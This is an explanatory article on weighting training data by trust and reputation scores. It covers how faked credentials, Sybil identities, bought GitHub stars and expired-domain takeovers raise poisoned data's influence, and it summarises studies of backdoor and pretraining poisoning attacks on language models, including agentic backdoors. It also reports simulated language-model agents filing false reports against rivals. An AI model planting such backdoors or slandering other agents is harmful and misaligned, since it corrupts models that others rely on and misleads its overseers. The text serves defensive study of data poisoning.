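# Faked Reputation Signals in Quality-Weighted Machine Learning

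## What is quality-weighted learning, and which signals does it trust?

Quality-weighted learning trains a machine-learning model by giving more weight to data that is estimated to be of higher quality. Some estimates come from the data itself. Others come from what the trainer knows about the supplier, such as whether anyone has checked the contribution or how the supplier's earlier contributions turned out. Information about suppliers is attractive when data comes from many parties whose reliability differs a lot, such as hospitals, research labs, paid annotators and anonymous volunteers, but dishonest suppliers can fake it.

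Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, simulated a case of this. Contributors send labelled examples to a trainer, and each contribution carries a verification score between 0 and 1 for how far someone has independently checked it. A hostile minority sends examples with wrong labels. Most of these attackers have poor credentials, but four in ten have faked their way to scores between 0.65 and 0.85, while honest contributors score between 0.30 and 0.70. If the trainer weights each example by its score, a successful attacker scoring 0.75 gets 1.25 times the influence of a well-documented honest contributor scoring 0.60, and almost twice the influence of a poorly documented one scoring 0.40. In the simulation, the resulting model made more errors than one whose trainer ignored credentials and filtered on the data alone.

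### Weights, poisoning and federated learning

Ordinary training counts every example equally. The model makes a prediction, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in the direction that changes the error fastest. The gradient is the vector that gives this direction. A sample weight is a number that sets how much an example counts.

Trainers can use weights to sample examples or to select them. Weighted sampling draws examples with probability proportional to their weight, so examples with weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 come up 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. Weighted selection trains only on the examples with the highest weights. If the trainer keeps the top two of those three, it drops the third and counts the other two equally, so only the order of the weights matters. Zahn and colleagues mostly use selection and keep the top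 70%, because it excludes low-weight data completely. Excluding data can reduce accuracy when none of it is bad. On a small wine dataset with no bad labels, their method had an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for training on everything.

A cruder alternative to weighting is to discard doubtful data. Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) compared the two on California house prices in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*. They marked between 10% and 90% of the training data as suspect, moved about half of the suspect entries two degrees north, and gave suspect entries a trust score of 1 and the rest a score of 10. Down-weighting the suspect data generally beat discarding it, since a record with a false latitude still has the correct income and price. When the suspect share was small, discarding it did almost no harm.

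Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the finished model makes errors. In label flipping, the attacker changes only an example's label, so that a picture of a 3 is labeled as an 8. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and relabels them, and the model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. The *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition that writes standards for recording where digital files come from, gives the example of a face-recognition system that lets an attacker log in as someone else. Backdoors are harder to notice than flipped labels because accuracy on clean data stays high, and Zahn and colleagues did not test any backdoor attacks.

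In federated learning, contributors keep their data, train a copy of the model on their own machines, and send only the resulting changes to a server, which combines these updates into one shared model. The server cannot inspect anyone's labels. Uses include phone keyboards and medical imaging across hospitals (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *SpectralKrum*). The standard method, federated averaging, weights each update by the contributor's share of the total data. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights it by data size times reputation, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Two hospitals with equal amounts of data and reputations of 0.9 and 0.3 would then have 75% and 25% of the influence, instead of the half each they would have under federated averaging.

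### Content signals, and how Krum works

A content signal is a quality estimate computed from the data or its gradients, regardless of who supplied the data. A trust signal is information about the contributor or source, which a trainer can use without examining the data. *Learning from Quality, Not for It* (Sabella, 2026) similarly distinguishes reliability inferred from the course of training (an example whose error stays high looks suspect) from explicit metadata that exists independently of the training error. The distinction is less clear when a system computes reputation during training from contributors' updates, as in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026).

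Krum is the best-known content signal for gradients, and the one that ANML builds on. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* because a single hostile ("Byzantine") participant can defeat averaging. They proved that if the server combines gradients by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other gradients can make the sum equal any vector. The proof also covers reputation weights used alone, because an attacker can offset a low weight by sending a larger vector.

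Suppose four honest contributors send the gradients A (2, 1), B (2, 2), C (3, 2) and D (1, 2), and an attacker sends E (−4, −3), which points in roughly the opposite direction. The honest average is (2, 1.75), but including E lowers it to (0.8, 0.8). If E were (−13, −12), the average would be (−1, −1), and the model would move roughly opposite to the honest average.

Krum replaces the average with a choice:

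1. The operator assumes an upper limit f on the number of hostile gradients among the n received. Here n is 5 and f is 1. The method requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so five is the smallest group that can tolerate one attacker.
2. For each gradient, Krum finds the n − f − 2 closest others, which here means two.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the gradient's score.
4. The gradient with the lowest score becomes the update, and Krum ignores the rest.

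| Gradient | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbours | Krum score | Rescaled to 0–1 (ANML's q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| B (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| C (3, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| D (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| E (−4, −3) | 50 and 52 | 102 | 0.00 |

B wins, and it would still win if E sent (−13, −12). If the score summed the distances to every other gradient instead of only the near neighbours, two attackers could cooperate. One would send an enormous vector to shift the centre of the whole group, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre and get the best score.

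A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of keeping one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners prefer it and give the first proof that it is robust. ANML treats each training example as a separate contributor, gives each a Krum-style score, and rescales the scores as in the last column of the table. The trainer then keeps the top 70% of examples, so the baseline that Zahn and colleagues call Krum is closer to MultiKrum.

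All of this depends on honest gradients lying close together. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution, but real contributors often don't. If E were an honest clinic with unusual patients, the arithmetic in the table would be the same and the clinic would score zero. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) lists Krum among the rules that typically need similar data across contributors. When Tripathi and colleagues split a ten-class image dataset so unevenly that some contributors held only a few classes, Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy across their attacks, lower than a simple coordinate-by-coordinate median.

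### ANML's four factors

ANML, short for Attribution-Native Machine Learning, puts content and trust signals into one weight, w = q × v × r × T. The factor q is the Krum-style score. The verification score v describes how far someone has checked the contribution, and the reputation score r summarises the contributor's track record. T reduces the weight of old data exponentially, at a rate that depends on the field: the half-life is about 700 years for mathematics, 7 years for fast-moving machine-learning research and 1.4 years for news. Zahn and colleagues suggest these values for the two trust signals:

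| Verification (v) | Value | Reputation (r) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced by an independent party | 0.90–0.95 | Top contributor in the field | 0.90–0.95 |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 0.80–0.90 | Established, good record | 0.70–0.90 |
| Institutional affiliation verified | 0.60–0.70 | New contributor | 0.30–0.50 |
| Self-attested only | 0.20–0.30 | History of low-quality data | 0.10–0.30 |
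| Flagged or retracted | 0.05–0.10 | | |

Peer-reviewed data (0.85) from an established contributor (0.80) has a combined trust factor of 0.68, while self-attested data (0.25) from a newcomer (0.40) has 0.10. With q and T equal, the first dataset counts almost seven times as much as the second, and anyone who could obtain the right labels would gain most of that difference. The authors present the ranges as realistic but did not estimate them from real contributors, and every trust score in their experiments is simulated.

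Because the factors are multiplied, one very low factor makes the whole weight low, which is useful if that factor is correct. But if v and r are noisy, their errors multiply too. Zahn and colleagues therefore recommend a variant that turns q and v × r into two separate sets of proportions and averages them.

### The case for trust signals

The argument for using trust signals, even though people can fake them, is that content signals can miss differences in contributors' expertise. In the five-gradient example, the honest contributors' q values are within a hundredth of one another, so a trainer couldn't tell from them that B came from a leading specialist and D from a careful beginner.

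Zahn and colleagues tested this with a pool of contributors, a quarter of them hostile and the rest split equally between novices, intermediates and experts. Krum kept 88% of the experts' examples, 75% of the novices' and 31% of the attackers'. ANML kept 100%, 78% and none, and the model's error fell from 15.5% to 8.6%. ANML's preference for experts is less impressive given that the experimenters assigned experts the highest scores. They don't say how the data differed between tiers, but it presumably did, since Krum favoured experts over novices without access to the scores. Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from removing the attackers' remaining examples.

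The other half of the argument is about subtle corruption. Suppose the attacker in the example, E, moves from (−4, −3) to (1, 1), so that its gradient is slightly wrong instead of absurd. E's two nearest neighbours are then each at squared distance 1, so E ties with A, B and D for the best score and gets a q of 1. Honest C has the worst score of the five, and its q drops to 0.

A larger experiment in the same paper varied how subtle the corruption was. It used Digits, a set of 1,797 small images of handwritten numerals, split among ten federated workers, four of them hostile. Obvious corruption moved each label five places along (a 1 became a 6), and subtle corruption changed it to that of a similar-looking numeral. Zahn and colleagues mixed the two in eleven proportions. They measured detectability as the correlation between an example's error during training and whether its label was false.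 They then compared defences that judge examples one by one with defences that judge each contributor as a whole.

| Share of corruption that is subtle | Detectability | Gain, example by example | Gain, by contributor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 57.5% | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 51.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 34.3% | 86.6% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 16.7% | 87.8% | 5.3 |

Across the eleven conditions, the ratio and detectability correlate at −0.93. The direction of this result is plausible because each worker labels up to 180 images. A single ambiguous label is weak evidence, but if each image provides weak, independent evidence, averaging over 100 of them reduces the noise to a tenth of that for one image. The write-up is careless in places. The text gives ten trials per condition but the table gives five, and the examples of similar-looking classes are cats, dogs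 and aeroplanes, although the dataset consists of numerals.

A bigger problem is that the gain comes from pooling evidence about each source, which a trainer can do with content signals alone if it knows which examples came from the same contributor. This weakens Zahn and colleagues' interpretation of the experiment as an explanation of why v and r help. The sweep is good evidence for recording who contributed each example, but much weaker evidence for trusting contributors' credentials.

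The direct evidence that credentials help comes from runs in which the simulated scores mostly matched the truth. With 30% of the wine data mislabelled, the error rate was 26.0% with equal weighting, 12.4% with Krum, and 4.6% with q × v × r. Averaged over the wine data and a breast-cancer dataset, v × r, which uses no content signal, cut error by 51% relative to Krum, and all three factors together cut it by 56%. Trust signals also helped on Covertype, a forest-cover dataset with 20,000 examples and seven classes, where Krum raised the error rate from 29.3% with no defence to 34.1% and ANML lowered it to 28.8%.

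These gains depend on how the experimenters generated the scores. In the wine runs, 70% of good contributors received verification scores between 0.70 and 0.85, while 80% of bad ones received low scores. Murphy and colleagues likewise based their trust scores on their own knowledge of which data they might have altered, and Sabella, whose method adjusts a model's reliance on each column of a table, derived the quality labels exactly from the injected corruption. All three show that accurate information about sources is valuable, but not that a real verification or reputation system would supply it.

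### Where such weighting is in use

Quality weighting is most clearly established in crowdsourcing. Platforms that collect ratings or labels from many workers commonly estimate the right answers from the responses, weight each worker by closeness to those estimates, recompute the answers with the new weights, and repeat. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, treat this procedure as the field's current practice. At least one product also includes trust weights outside training. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a released memory system for AI agents that by default ranks stored notes partly by the channel they arrived on, from 0 for untrusted channels to 1 for the system itself, but the trust term in the shipped configuration was too small to have any effect.

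Most of the rest is still at the proposal stage. Hao and Duan say that when developers fine-tune language models on human preferences between pairs of answers, they normally give early feedback equal weight. Hao and Duan propose that after each round, once the platform learns the true outcome, it shrink each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of that worker's reports. In federated learning, Jia and colleagues tested their reputation-weighted averaging on 1,000 machines, and *FedAgain* (2026) proposes trust weights for hospitals that jointly train a model to identify kidney stones.

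Provenance metadata, which records where data came from and who handled it, could supply scores for any of these schemes. Project Alvarium, an industry effort that Murphy and colleagues took as their model, rates data from 1 to 10 according to the devices and networks it has passed through. C2PA already publishes guidance on attaching signed credentials to training datasets to detect tampering, but it doesn't propose using them to weight data. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it, so a dataset whose labels were wrong from the start can still have one.

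## When does weighting make training data worse?

Weighting makes training data worse when it gives bad examples more influence than equal weighting would. That depends on who holds the high scores and how the trainer turns scores into weights. The same scores can improve a dataset or make it worse, depending on where the trainer sets the cut-off. The calculations below are the author's own, not published results, and use little beyond averages.

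### What weighting does to the share of bad data

Let b be the share of submitted examples that are bad. Let Y be 1 for a good example and 0 for a bad one, so the average of Y is 1 − b. Let w be an example's weight and w̄ the average weight. Under weighted sampling, the probability of drawing a good example is the total weight of the good examples divided by the total weight of all examples. Dividing both totals by the number of examples gives mean(wY) / w̄.

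The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so here

cov(w, Y) = mean(wY) − w̄ × (1 − b).

Rearranging gives mean(wY), and dividing by w̄ gives a good share of (1 − b) + cov(w, Y) / w̄. Everything else is bad:

**effective contamination = b − cov(w, Y) / w̄**

Effective contamination is the share of bad data after weighting. If good examples tend to have higher weights, the covariance between quality and weight is positive, and effective contamination falls below b, the share of bad data before weighting. It stays at b if the covariance is zero and rises above b if the covariance is negative, which is called inverted weighting.

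Because Y takes only two values, the covariance is b(1 − b) times the difference between the average weights of good and bad data. When the trainer uses the scores as weights, this difference is the signal gap. The whole expression simplifies to b times the average weight of bad examples, divided by w̄. If bad examples average 1.2 times the overall mean weight, contamination rises by a fifth.

Selection fits the same formula, with a weight of 1 for each example the trainer keeps and 0 for each one dropped. Filtering web text is a common case. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who plants comments under web pages by replacing real comments with hostile ones in stored copies of the pages. They then ran the pages through the public filtering tools behind Dolma 3, a training corpus for language models.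 After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the pages with natural ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The filters removed more than nine in ten pages but hardly changed the share with planted comments. If 1% of such pages had carried planted comments before filtering, about 0.8% would have carried them afterwards. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a planted comment passes depends mostly on the article above it.

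### One set of scores, many outcomes

In a hypothetical set of 100 examples, 70 are honest and score about 0.3. Twelve are bad and have a faked score of 0.6. The other 18 are bad and score 0.1 because their contributors failed to fake anything. The proportions follow Zahn and colleagues' simulation of faked credentials.

The bad examples' scores add up to 12 × 0.6 + 18 × 0.1 = 9, an average of 0.3 over 30 examples. That is also the honest average, so the signal gap and the correlation between score and quality are both zero. A trainer who checked only the correlation would probably conclude that the score was useless but harmless. The middle column of the table shows the result of using it anyway. In the last column, all 30 bad examples have the faked score.

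| How the trainer uses the score | Bad share, 12 of 30 faked | Bad share, all 30 faked |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% | 30% |
| Samples by its square root | 28% | 38% |
| Samples by the score | 30% | 46% |
| Samples by its square | 42% | 63% |
| Keeps the top 82 | 15% | 37% |
| Keeps the top 70 | 17% | 43% |
| Keeps the top 40 | 30% | 75% |
| Keeps the top 30 | 40% | 100% |
| Keeps the top 12 | 100% | 100% |

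Sampling by the score leaves contamination unchanged when 12 scores are faked, as the formula predicts. Selection can lower or raise it, depending on how many examples the trainer keeps. The 12 fakers rank first, the honest examples next, and the 18 failed attackers last. Keeping 82 examples removes exactly those 18 and halves the contamination. Each further cut removes only honest examples, so contamination rises, and at 40 examples it is back to its original level.

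These results are consistent with the covariance identity, which applies to the weight used in training, not to the score behind it. The score has zero correlation with quality here, but the correlation between the 0-or-1 weight and quality depends on the cutoff. Keeping the top 70 examples retains 58 of the 70 honest ones (83%) and 12 of the 30 bad ones (40%), so the weight correlates positively with quality. Keeping the top 30 retains only 18 honest examples (26%) and the same 12 bad ones, so the correlation is negative.

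A correlation averages over everyone, so the 12 fakers, each 0.3 above the mean, exactly cancel the 18 failed attackers, each 0.2 below it (3.6 against 3.6). The effect of selection depends on where the cut-off falls. A lenient cut-off removes only the lowest-scoring examples, which are all bad, so the score helps. A randomly chosen honest example also outscores a randomly chosen bad one 60% of the time. But a strict cut-off keeps only the highest-scoring examples, which are all fake.

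Squaring the scores does harm for a related reason. It raises a faker's weight from twice an honest example's to four times. It also lowers the weight of failed attackers, but they had too little to begin with for this to compensate. ANML's product v × r has much the same effect as squaring if the attackers who fake verification also fake reputation. Taking the square root of the scores reduces the differences between weights, and does slightly better than ignoring the scores.

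Zahn and colleagues found that stricter cut-offs lowered ANML's error on the wine data. The error was 8.2% when ANML kept 90% of the examples, 4.6% when it kept 70%, and 3.8% when it kept half. But the 70% figure comes from their main wine run, in which most scores matched the truth and few attackers outranked honest contributors. The benefit of a stricter cut-off should not be assumed to hold in a system where the highest scores are the ones worth faking.

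A clearly positive correlation between score and quality doesn't guarantee cleaner data either. Suppose only 5 of the 30 bad examples have the faked score and the other 25 score 0.1. The correlation is now 0.46, and sampling by the score cuts contamination from 30% to 21%. But half of the 10 highest-scoring examples are bad, including all of the top 5. There is no universal correlation above which trust signals become safe. Zahn and colleagues measured a break-even of about 0.5, but they compared against Krum rather than equal weighting, and the figure depends on their mix of scores and their cut-off.

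### Why errors in the score matter most at the top

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the general form of this problem. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. In their model, each candidate has a true value G, but the selector sees only a measure M, which is G plus an error. They examined how the correlation between M and G among the candidates with the highest M changes as the selector becomes more demanding.

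Whether weighting makes training data worse depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that the correlation between the measure and the goal fades extremely slowly among top candidates. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal is bounded, this correlation eventually reaches zero, and selecting more strictly is then useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting more strictly is harmful. Under a power law, huge errors are uncommon but far from negligible, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the strong form occurs when errors follow such a law and have a sufficiently thicker tail than the goal.

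They also derive a rule of thumb for such heavy-tailed errors. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures of quality come close to.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to faked credentials, because most of the theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value. Under that assumption, excessive selection can erase a signal's benefit, but it can't make the selected group worse than the original pool. Errors have the same distribution for everyone, so a better candidate is at least as likely to clear any cut-off. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, for example, average quality rises with selection, then falls back to what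 it would have been without selection.

Faking breaks the assumption because attackers concentrate the large upward errors on bad data, which is how the top 30 in the example can be worse than the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a worst-case theorem for errors that depend on quality in this way. If worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, selection can drive the average true value down without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. So a trainer who knows the average and spread of a reputation system's errors still doesn't know whether it is safe to train on the data the system ranks highest.

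### When every bad example has a faked score

If all 30 bad examples score 0.6, as in the last column of the table, the signal gap is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.063, and the average weight is 0.39. Effective contamination under sampling is therefore 0.30 + 0.063 / 0.39, or 46%. Keeping the top 70 examples gives 43% contamination.

Every bad example here outranks every honest one, so any rule that gives higher scores higher weights will either leave contamination at 30% or raise it. No cut-off gives a good result, whereas a lenient one could with zero correlation. The trainer would do better to ignore the score. Inverting it would work better still, but only a trainer who already knew about the attack would have a reason to do that. Sampling raises contamination less than strict selection because no example has more than twice the weight of another, a limit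 that a trainer can also impose on purpose.

Some measurements by Zahn and colleagues give an idea of what these percentages cost. They trained on the wine data with equal weights and different shares of wrong labels:

| Share of wrong labels | Error rate with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 14.8% |
| 30% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 48.8% |

By interpolation between the rows, the top-70 cut would lower the error from 25% to about 13% when 12 bad examples have faked scores, and raise it to about 41% when all 30 do. This rough conversion ignores the added error from training on fewer examples, and it is based on one small dataset with randomly flipped labels.

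### Harm that the share doesn't capture

Effective contamination is a reasonable measure for label flipping, where false labels have to outweigh true ones on similar examples. It is less suited to backdoors, because honest data almost never contains the trigger. Even a large amount of honest data therefore has little in it to contradict what a model learns about the trigger from the poisoned examples.

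Researchers nevertheless used to describe these attacks in percentages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let an attacker control 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data, the mostly web text on which developers first train such a model. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, still worked at 0.001%. But the team trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of poisoned documents was always proportional to the percentage, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

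Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated them. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Three runs per configuration produced 72 models. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

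The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference that had little effect on the outcome. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

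In the 100-example table, the top 70, the top 30 and the top 12 all contain the same 12 bad examples, although their share rises from 17% to 100%. Equal weighting keeps all 30 bad examples. If a backdoor needed 20 bad examples to work, any of the three cuts would stop it, but equal weighting would not. If it needed only 10, neither equal weighting nor any of the cuts would stop it. A cut can therefore raise effective contamination and still stop a backdoor, or lower contamination and fail to stop one.

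With weighted sampling, a trainer may draw a highly weighted document several times. If an attacker's 125 documents had twice the average weight, they would get about 250 exposures in a run as long as one pass through the data. Souly and colleagues planted 250 different documents, so it is an open question whether 125 documents seen twice would work as well. Developers already repeat trusted sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia often gets extra weight in training, and they cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the English edition shortly before the periodic snapshots that developers download. Any poison in those snapshots would get the extra weight too.

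A fixed count also allows an estimate of the attacker's workload. Graf and colleagues calculated that a hostile comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, and that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones through. Most attempts fail because only 3.4% of pages have comments. By the same figures, an attacker who targeted only pages with comments, and could post on all of them, would need about 6,300 pages.

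The figure of 250 documents, however, comes from tests of simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something harder, which was to make a software agent run an attacker's command even after all the later training. In one series of runs, the attack worked on 20% of test prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and on 1.4% when 2,500 documents were poisoned. That is ten times Souly and colleagues' number, for a much weaker effect. Because the size of the dataset was fixed, these runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the data, and there was only one run at each of the lower rates. They do suggest that the number of documents an attacker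 needs depends heavily on what the backdoor is supposed to do.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network that could already read handwritten digits. The fine-tuning data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Including 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning raised that figure to 60.5%. Including 9,000 extra clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

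Their explanation is that the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned images, so those images don't show whether the label 7 goes with the patch or the digit. Clean images show the same digits with their correct labels, so the network learns to link the 7 to the patch. Even before the clean data, the backdoor nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4. The clean data spread it to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

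In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The backdoor made a language model answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. It worked on none of the test prompts when all the data was poisoned and on 58.7% when 30% was. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in a version with 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data did weaken an attack. In one, backdoors planted in human preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

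Trust weighting may make training data worse when a poisoned batch sits among trusted data of the same kind. Giving the trusted examples more weight lowers effective contamination, but Clarke and colleagues' results suggest it may also supply the contrast that teaches the model its trigger.

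## How do hostile contributors get high scores?

In the simulation behind ANML, four in ten attackers start with high scores. Real attackers have to obtain them, and every way of doing so uses up resources such as accounts, money, time or good data. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, an older study of file-sharing and trading networks by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, sorts attacks mainly by their goal. Attackers may inflate their own reputation, escape a bad record by starting again under a new name (whitewashing), or slander others. Sorting attacks by resource is more useful to a trainer because it shows what an attacker would need.

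| Route | What it uses up | Effect on the score | Does the evidence concern training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many identities that endorse one another | Accounts or automation | Raises reputation based on endorsements | No: software packages |
| Buying endorsements | Money | Raises reputation based on endorsements | No: stars on a code-sharing site |
| Taking over a trusted identity or address | Money, or brief access | Transfers the whole score | Yes: image datasets, web text, annotators' accounts |
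| Behaving well, then cheating | Time | Raises reputation based on track record | No: a code repository |
| Mixing good and bad contributions | Good contributions | Keeps reputation from collapsing | No: AI agents' reports about each other |
| Satisfying a certifier that checks little | A fee or some paperwork | Raises verification | Partly: annotators' accounts |

Slander is missing from the table because it lowers other people's scores, but it can work just as well. Weighted selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an attacker can move up by pushing honest contributors down. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, observed this in simulations where language-model agents competed for users or fish and could report each other for breaking rules. The researchers had fine-tuned half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code. In two of the three environments,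 these agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Under the simplest rule, which removed any agent that another reported, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

### Many identities that endorse one another

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many contributors. The attack raises any reputation score that counts endorsements, ratings or completed transactions. Requiring proof of each transaction is only a limited defense. Hoffman and colleagues point out that colluding identities can trade with each other, and so produce positive feedback on real transactions faster than honest participants do.

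A large case came to light in November 2025 on npm, the public registry of JavaScript software. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes packages with little or no working code, which automated scripts had published to collect rewards from tea.xyz, which pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency. Many packages listed one another as dependencies (software they need to run), forming circles that inflated their metrics. OSV's *MAL-2025-168805* (2025), an entry for one of these packages in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the purpose of such scripts as "to inflate developer reputation scores".

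The campaign needed few accounts. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* mentions earlier reports of roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, or more than 4,400 packages per account. Limiting new accounts would probably have done little, since the endorsements came from the packages. Although the case doesn't involve training data, it shows that a score based on how many other items depend on an item is easy to inflate if anyone can create those other items for free.

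### Buying endorsements

An attacker can pay someone else to run fake accounts. On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, users can give a project a star, and developers often consider the number of stars when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers who charge from $0.10 to $1.62 per star and often promise delivery within hours. At the lower prices, 50 stars cost about $6.

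He et al. searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars, for two suspicious patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. Since real newcomers sometimes do this, the researchers counted such stars only in repositories that had at least 50 of them. The second is lockstep activity by a group of at least 50 accounts across at least 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers can hardly avoid this pattern if they reuse accounts and have to deliver stars on time.

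The search flagged about six million stars in 26,254 repositories, more than four-fifths of them through the lockstep pattern. But fake accounts also star popular projects as camouflage, so a repository with some fake stars hasn't necessarily bought any. To exclude such projects, He and colleagues kept only repositories that had more than 50 suspected stars in at least one month, making up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of the repository's all-time total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The six million in the paper's title is the count before this filtering.

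Outsiders can't check whether a given star is fake, so the evidence for the method is indirect. The method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had already identified. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were involved in some kind of misconduct, though some false accusations are likely.

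The fake stars brought little real attention. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars in the following month and 0.03% more in the month after. For a 1% increase in real stars, the figures were 0.36% and 0.15%. After two months, a history of fake stars went with slightly fewer real ones. These correlations may not be causal, as He and colleagues suggest that a short-sighted maintainer may both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, although that archive covers just five programming languages.

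Someone who opens a repository with 200 stars and no discussion may become suspicious, but a formula that uses only the star count will give it full weight. However, 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, so a crawler that collected code occasionally would miss many of them. He and colleagues did not study training data, and their results show only that buyers can fake stars cheaply and in bulk.

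### Taking over something that others already trust

A takeover gives the attacker the whole score at once, including parts that are slow to fake, such as the age of an account. The clearest evidence from training data is in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which examined image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. The maintainers distribute the list, and each trainer downloads the images separately. An address is on the list because of the image that was there when the maintainers collected it. If the owner later stops paying for the domain, anyone can buy it and put up other images, which trainers will then download. Carlini and colleagues call what the buyer acquires "residual trust".

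At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.5% of the images in a face dataset from 2010, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, which came out in 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

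Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded the images. They served no images, but they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. This made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

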